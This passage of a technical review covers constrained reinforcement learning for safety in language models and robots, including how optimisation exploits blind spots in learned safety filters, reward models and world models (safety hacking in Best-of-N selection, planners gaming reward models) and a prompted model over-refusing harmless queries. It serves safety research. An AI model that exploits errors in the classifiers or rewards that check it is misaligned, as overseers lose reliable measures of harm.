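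*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses oscillation by adding an optimistic step to the updates of the policy and the multiplier, and proves convergence guarantees. The simplest optimistic update is computed as if the latest change in the violation will continue. For the multiplier, this amounts to the ordinary running total of violations plus a term for the current violation, which is PID control without the derivative term.

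Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic, instead of PPO. This change has the most measured consequences. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division can cancel the Lagrange multiplier.

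Han (2026) gives the calculation in *Safety as a Budget*. On a harmful prompt, an answer with harm probability p earns 1 − p and pays a penalty of λp, for a total of 1 − (1 + λ)p. Dividing by the standard deviation of the totals removes the factor 1 + λ. If four answers have harm probabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, their standardised rewards are 0.58 for each harmless answer and −1.73 for the harmful one, whatever λ is. In Han's experiment, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without effect. The trained models gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO with no safety limit.

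In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them with the multipliers. They concede that this no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian. For instance, a violation counts for more in a group where it is rare, because the standard deviation of the cost is smaller there. But raising a constraint's multiplier now reliably increases the pressure to satisfy that constraint.

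The experiments used a driving benchmark and a model with 3 billion parameters. Collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction were each allowed in at most 1% of trajectories. On real scenes, reinforcement learning with separate standardisation raised the overall score from 0.651 to 0.774, compared with 0.743 for shared standardisation and 0.737 for PPO-Lagrangian. On harder synthetic scenes, PPO-Lagrangian scored slightly higher, at 0.536 against 0.516. None of the trained models met all three limits. With separate standardisation, the car stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes, well short of the required 99%.

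The same comparison on school mathematics used correctness as a constraint and short answers as the reward. Separate standardisation raised the share of correct answers from 64.0% to 71.2% for the smallest model and from 73.1% to 88.7% for the largest. PPO-Lagrangian reached 60.4% and 89.1% on the same two models, so the advantage of omitting the critic disappeared at the largest size. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate standardisation to robots that follow language instructions, and takes its practice episodes and costs from a learned world model.

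### When the cost model has the wrong average

A cost model that ranks answers well can still make the multiplier enforce the wrong limit. GRPO relies on the ranking because it compares answers to the same prompt, but the multiplier update compares the average score with the limit d, so that average must be accurate. If the scores are too high by b on average, a multiplier that settles between its bounds holds the true rate at d − b instead of d.

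Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. An existing 4-billion-parameter model served as the scorer, but its average refusal probability was 18% where the labelled rate was 2%. With that 16-point overestimate, meeting the 10% refusal limit would have required a true refusal rate of 10 − 16 = −6%. The multiplier on the refusal limit therefore kept rising, reaching between 1.5 and 3.0 by the end of training, and pushed the model away from refusing, in opposition to the limit on harm.

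The repair takes about 200 labels for each type of judgement. Han fits a curve that preserves the ranking but corrects the average, and applies it in the penalty and in the multiplier's update. The basic reward keeps the raw scores, because the curve gives many different answers the same score, which erases useful comparisons. The table shows harmful answers to 1,037 test prompts, averaged over three runs. Both constrained versions use separate standardisation.

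| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no limits | 8.9% |
| Limits, raw scores | 7.6% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% |

To confirm that the average was responsible, Han distorted the scores of a second, better-calibrated scorer without changing their order. Raising every probability to the power 0.3 made harm and refusal look more common, and both multipliers rose to their maximum of 10. Cubing the probabilities made both look less common. The multipliers fell to zero, and harmful answers rose to 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores.

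The limit controlled the rate of harmful answers, but only roughly. In single runs with the second scorer, models trained with limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harmful answers to 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% of test prompts, respectively. The 5% run exceeded its limit, and its multiplier was still rising when training stopped after 80 steps.

Copying the final multiplier into a new run as a fixed weight failed here, as it probably would have for the quadrotor. In the 10% run, λ peaked at 2.0 and ended at 1.42. A fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0% harmful answers, about the same as having no limit. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, close to the run with an adjusted λ.

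Instructing the model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harm almost as much, bringing harmful answers down to 5.0%. But the instructed model also refused 25% of the harmless test queries, which were chosen to look risky, while the model with corrected limits refused 4%.

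## What a satisfied constraint guarantees

A policy can meet its training constraint and still be unsafe. The limit may apply to an average, which still allows rare disasters, the safety model may underestimate the harm, and the tests may be too short to reveal either problem.

### Averages, probabilities and worst cases

Suppose three policies have the following costs.

| Cost per episode | Average | Share of episodes above 5 | Average of the worst 5% | Largest |
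|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 in one episode out of 10, otherwise 0 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 in one episode out of 100, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1% | 20 | 100 |

All three policies satisfy a limit of 1 on the average cost. If at most 5% of episodes may cost more than 5 (a chance constraint), the policy that often costs 10 violates the limit, but the one that occasionally costs 100 satisfies it, because how far an episode exceeds the threshold doesn't matter. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share of episodes, here the worst 5%. Under a CVaR limit of 15, the policy that often costs 10 is acceptable and the one that occasionally costs 100 is not. If the running total may never pass 5 in any state the agent reaches, only the policy that always costs 1 is acceptable.

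A limit on the share of harmful trajectories is also a chance constraint, so it too ignores how severe each harmful episode is.

An agent can also respect a chance constraint on a cumulative cost if it knows the total so far. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues add this total to the state and penalise only the trajectories that exceed the limit. In their example the limit is 4, two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. An ordinary penalty must exceed 2.5 per unit of cost before the agent prefers the third route, but a penalty applied only to over-limit trajectories must exceed just 1 per unit. Penalising only the excess above the limit gives a constraint on the average excess, which is closely related to CVaR. However, the designer chooses the penalty and finds out afterwards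 which limit it corresponds to, so some trial and error is again needed.

Limits on every state suit harms that are unacceptable even when the average is good. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a car's minimum distance from other vehicles and a drone's permitted range of altitudes. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, aim to enforce this kind of limit without a multiplier. Their agent learns a safety value for each action, based on the smallest safety margin it expects to meet afterwards, and uses that value to cap the action's task value, however much reward the action brings. The designer has to supply the margin for every state, such as the distance to an obstacle, on a scale that matches the rewards. The proof covers finite state spaces. With neural networks, violations during testing were close to zero,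 but not zero.

### How the safety model's error adds to the limit

With a learned safety model, training limits the predicted harm E[Ĉ], while the actual share of harmful trajectories is E[C]. The difference between two averages is the average of the differences, and the size of an average is at most the average size, so

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[C]-\mathbb{E}[\hat C]\,\bigr| = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[C-\hat C]\,\bigr| \le \mathbb{E}\,|C-\hat C| .$$

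If predicted harm is at most d, actual harm is at most d plus the average error on the right. With a limit of 5%, actual harm is at most 6% if the average error is 1%, and at most 25% if it is 20%.

This worst case assumes that every error is a missed harm. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that gives every trajectory a 5% probability of harm, when 5% are harmful, has an average absolute error of 9.5% but gets the overall rate exactly right.

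The main difficulty is that the averages are over trajectories of the trained policy, while the classifiers used with MBGE learned from the behaviour of an earlier agent. These classifiers were about 99% accurate in the continuous tasks, but a rare error can become common after training. Suppose one recorded trajectory in 200 drags the box along the fringe of the carpet, and the classifier wrongly labels this harmless. It can still be 99.5% accurate on the records. If the fringe is the fastest route that the classifier accepts, training may lead the policy to take it every time. Every trajectory would then cause harm, even though the predicted harm would be near zero.

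Optimisation makes this kind of outcome likely. When the classifier raises a false alarm, the policy learns to avoid the behaviour in question, so false alarms become rarer in its trajectories. When the classifier misses a harm, nothing discourages the behaviour, and it often earns more reward than the safe alternative. (If harmful behaviour did not pay, the designer would hardly need a constraint.)

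Measuring the real cost during training reveals a constraint violation but may not correct it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has no reward and no cost, and the unsafe one has a reward and cost of 1. The learned model predicts zero cost for both. If the real cost is used to update the multiplier, the multiplier rises forever, but the policy stays unsafe because its penalty is the multiplier times the predicted cost, which is zero. MBGE also uses the predicted cost to update the multiplier, so the multiplier would not rise.

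### Experiments on learned filters and rewards

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a very simple optimiser. It draws N candidates, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose a fraction ε of candidates are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe candidate. The probability of selecting one of them is

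$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

If a safety filter errs on each candidate independently with probability ε = 1%, the chance of at least one error is 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. A large enough search can therefore find an error even when the filter's average error rate is very small.

They also tested the effect on a language model, using 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and up to 256 candidate answers per prompt. A separate classifier judged the selected answers. As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of harmful selections rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model but the same candidates and filter, the share fell to 6.8%. Harmful answers that passed the filter were therefore selected more often only when the reward model favoured them. The theory covers independent draws from a fixed distribution. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive search, which steers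 later candidates towards high scores, could be worse, but they did not test it.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) comes closer to robot control, although its learned model predicts reward rather than harm. A planner sampled action sequences around a policy copied from demonstrations and favoured those that scored well under a reward model trained on human comparisons. The reward model agreed with 97% of held-out comparisons. The copied policy opened a drawer in all 10 runs, but when the planner searched aggressively for high predicted reward, it opened the drawer in none of 20. In a recorded episode, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

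Another of their reward models was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own proposals. The labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too similar to judge, and control experiments suggest that the order of those pairs mattered most for planning.

Even a rising success rate can be misleading. In *CriticHack* (2026), training against a learned visual reward raised a robot's success at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also learned to act on the wrong object. If the learned reward scores a failure higher than the behaviour it could replace, training favours the failure. The designer can look for such failures in the initial policy's behaviour before training.

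### Whether gradients find blind spots faster

The optimisers used by Wachi's group and by Bakshi and Bose only compare scores. MBGE also uses the classifier's derivatives, which show how to change a trajectory to reduce predicted harm fastest. Attackers use the same kind of derivative to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A pathwise gradient can lead the optimiser towards a blind spot in the classifier, whereas a score-function method finds one only if one of its random trajectories lands there.

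MBGE has less freedom than an attacker who can edit every number in the input. It can change a trajectory only through the policy's parameters, the transition model must be able to produce the changed trajectory, and one set of parameters must work for all starting states. It is unclear how much protection this gives.

The evidence that gradients make exploitation worse is indirect. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier hypothesis that image-generation methods with direct access to reward gradients are more prone to exploitation. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that a method that backpropagates the reward through the image generator raised that reward faster than reinforcement learning did. If the reward is flawed, faster progress may mean faster exploitation,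 but the comparison does not show whether it does.

Planners can produce adversarial plans without using gradients. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined planners that only sample and compare plans under a learned world model. In three settings, 52%, 16% and 7% of the final plans were adversarial. When the actions were clipped, the shares were 37%, 16% and 1%, so clipping helped in only two of the three settings.

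*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) found that its planner exploited the world model's derivatives with respect to the state. As a remedy, it removed those derivatives and kept the ones with respect to the action. Doing the same in MBGE would lose important information, because the state derivatives carry the effect of an early action to later states.

Smoothing the learned model looks more promising. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains a world model on the small input changes that most increase its error, which smooths the planning objective. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) flattens a learned reward for images by perturbing its inputs and parameters. A smoother safety classifier might also reduce the variance of the pathwise estimator.

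A learned transition model would give the policy a second model to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers a world model safe only if it never reverses the true ranking of two policies, which is a stricter test than predicting accurately on average.

### Relabelling, ensembles and stricter limits

The most direct remedy is to label the new policy's trajectories and retrain the safety model, as *TraCeS* does. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on episodes from their own planner. With aggressive search, the planner then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 when all the labels came from the original data.

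Relabelling helps only if the labellers look for the right harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that underestimates a specified hazard from a specification that omits the hazard. For example, if nobody checks the floor under the carpet, scratches there will go unlabelled even after thousands of extra labels are collected.

Another approach trains several models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of possible error. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average score raised success on the drawer task from 11 of 20 runs to 10 of 10 with synthetic labels. With human labels, the same method succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs. Models trained on the same labels share mistakes, and their disagreement underestimated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

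A stricter limit can compensate for an error of known size. If the average error on the policy's own trajectories is at most 1%, meeting a 4% limit guarantees at most 5% harm. If the error could be as high as 20%, no limit is strict enough for the bound to guarantee 5%.

The designer can also keep the policy close to behaviour that the labels cover. Let κ be the harmful share of the candidates that pass the filter, and let χ² measure how far the final selection departs from a random choice among them. Wachi and colleagues prove that the harmful share after selection is at most

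$$\kappa+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)} .$$

With κ = 1% and χ² = 1, the bound is about 11% for any number of candidates. It limits how much the search can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it cannot remove the original 1%. The restricted search is also not always safer than the unrestricted one. With the reward model that favoured safe answers, the restricted search selected harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the unrestricted search.

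Bakshi and Bose estimated the reward model's error from 100 pairs of the planner's proposals and used the estimate to restrict the search. When they ranked each pair by true return, the robot succeeded in every run of two tasks and kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. That person shared the model's mistakes, so someone who did not label the training data should rank the pairs.

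### Testing the trained policy

Testing the policy directly avoids the safety model's error. Evaluators freeze the policy, run it under the conditions of use, and have people inspect the results. If 95 of 100 independent test trajectories are safe, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true safe rate runs from about 89% to 98%, so the policy might still cause harm more than twice as often as a 5% limit allows.

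To show at 95% confidence that harm is below 5%, 59 trajectories without a failure are enough, because a policy with a 5% harm rate would pass this test with probability

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048 .$$

With 100 trajectories, one failure is acceptable but two are not, because a policy at the limit would have at most one failure 3.7% of the time and at most two 11.8% of the time. Inspecting 59 trajectories is little work compared with producing the 200,000 labels used for MBGE's classifiers in the continuous tasks.

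But a policy's harm rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing the 59-trajectory test. A multiplier tends to hold harm near the limit, and a policy exactly at the limit passes about one time in twenty. Even a policy with a true harm rate of 1% passes only 55% of the time. A designer who intends to demonstrate a harm rate below 5% should therefore train with a much lower limit.

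Repeated testing weakens the result. If a designer tests 20 policies that are all at the 5% limit and keeps any that pass, there is roughly a 60% chance that at least one will pass. The designer should choose the policy first and then test it on new trajectories.

Demonstrating a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trajectories without a failure, and demonstrating a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. A shorter test can easily mislead. The policy in the first table that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 has a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a disaster, in which case its measured average cost is zero.

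The human study of *TraCeS* has the same problem, because each method's result came from only 30 episodes, ten from each of three training runs. If those episodes were independent, the 95% interval for the true share of episodes without a fall would be 47% to 83% for *TraCeS* and 31% to 69% for RLSF. Episodes from the same training run are not independent evidence about a method, so the real uncertainty is greater.

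### Blocking actions and bounding updates

Some methods try to prevent violations instead of measuring them afterwards. They need different information in advance.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What it limits | Use with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | An explicit safety rule and a suitable model | Each action | Shield for known hazards, multiplier for other costs |
| Control barrier function | A safe set, its boundary function and a model of the motion | Each state | Barrier for known hazards, multiplier for other costs |
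| Constrained policy optimisation | A cost for each step and a limit | Average cost after each update | Replaces the running multiplier for that cost |
| Lyapunov method | A cost for each step, a limit and a policy that already meets it | Average cost after each update | Multiplier training can provide the first policy |

A shield checks each proposed action and blocks those that could break a given rule. If the rule is "never carry the box onto the carpet", the shield needs a model that can predict where each move will end. The shield can give a strong guarantee, but only for that rule and only as far as the model is correct.

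A control barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In discrete time, the controller may take only actions that satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge \rho\,h(s_t), \qquad 0\le\rho\le 1 .$$

If h starts positive, it can shrink but never become negative. Suppose h is the distance to a wall and ρ = 0.9. A robot 1 m from the wall may move at most 10 cm closer in one step, and a robot 10 cm away may move at most 1 cm closer. If the policy proposes a larger move, a safety filter substitutes the nearest permitted one.

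A filter normally has to remain active after training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses one only during training and adds a reward that teaches the policy to propose safe actions itself. A real humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. The paper also relates barriers in continuous time to a simulator's discrete steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter. This theory covers a simplified system with the filter on, so the evidence that the humanoid is safe without the filter is experimental.

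Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues, works on the average cost. Like CGPO, it looks at each update for the best small step that is predicted to meet the limit, but it does not need gradients from a simulator. Even an exactly solved CPO update can exceed the limit by as much as

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ bounds the size of the update and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400ε. An ε of only 0.02 would allow an overshoot of 28, which is more than a typical limit of 25. Actual overshoots can be much smaller, but the bound alone offers little reassurance.

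Lyapunov methods give each state s a budget L(s) for future cost. A policy is acceptable if

$$c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[L(s')]\le L(s)\ \text{ for every } s, \qquad L(s_0)\le d ,$$

where s′ is the next state. Each step pays its own cost and passes on no more than the rest of the budget, so the expected total from the start cannot exceed d. Chow and colleagues build L from the expected future costs of a policy that already meets the limit, plus a share of the unused allowance. After each update, the new policy can serve as the next baseline. Unlike CPO, the method also works with algorithms that reuse old experience.

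The budget is still an average. With no discounting, a state with a budget of 1 and a cost of 0.2 can pass on an average of 0.8 to the next state. So the policy may enter a state with a budget of 4 with probability 0.2, if the other possible next states have a budget of zero.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also starts from a safe policy but uses it as a fallback. The agent tracks the cost so far and pessimistically estimates how much more the safe policy would incur. It switches to that policy when necessary to stay within the budget, giving up some reward.

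CPO and Lyapunov methods can use the per-step surrogate costs of a learned safety model, but they then limit predicted harm and inherit the model's errors. Shields and barriers avoid this problem when an engineer writes the rule, but an engineer can't write one for a side effect that nobody foresaw. Low and colleagues therefore describe shields and barriers as complementary to learned constraints.

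If a filter used with a multiplier prevents every violation during training, the measured cost is zero and the multiplier falls to zero, even if the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions. Without the filter, the policy would take those actions. A designer who plans to remove the filter should also count its corrections as a cost, or first test the policy without it in a simulator.
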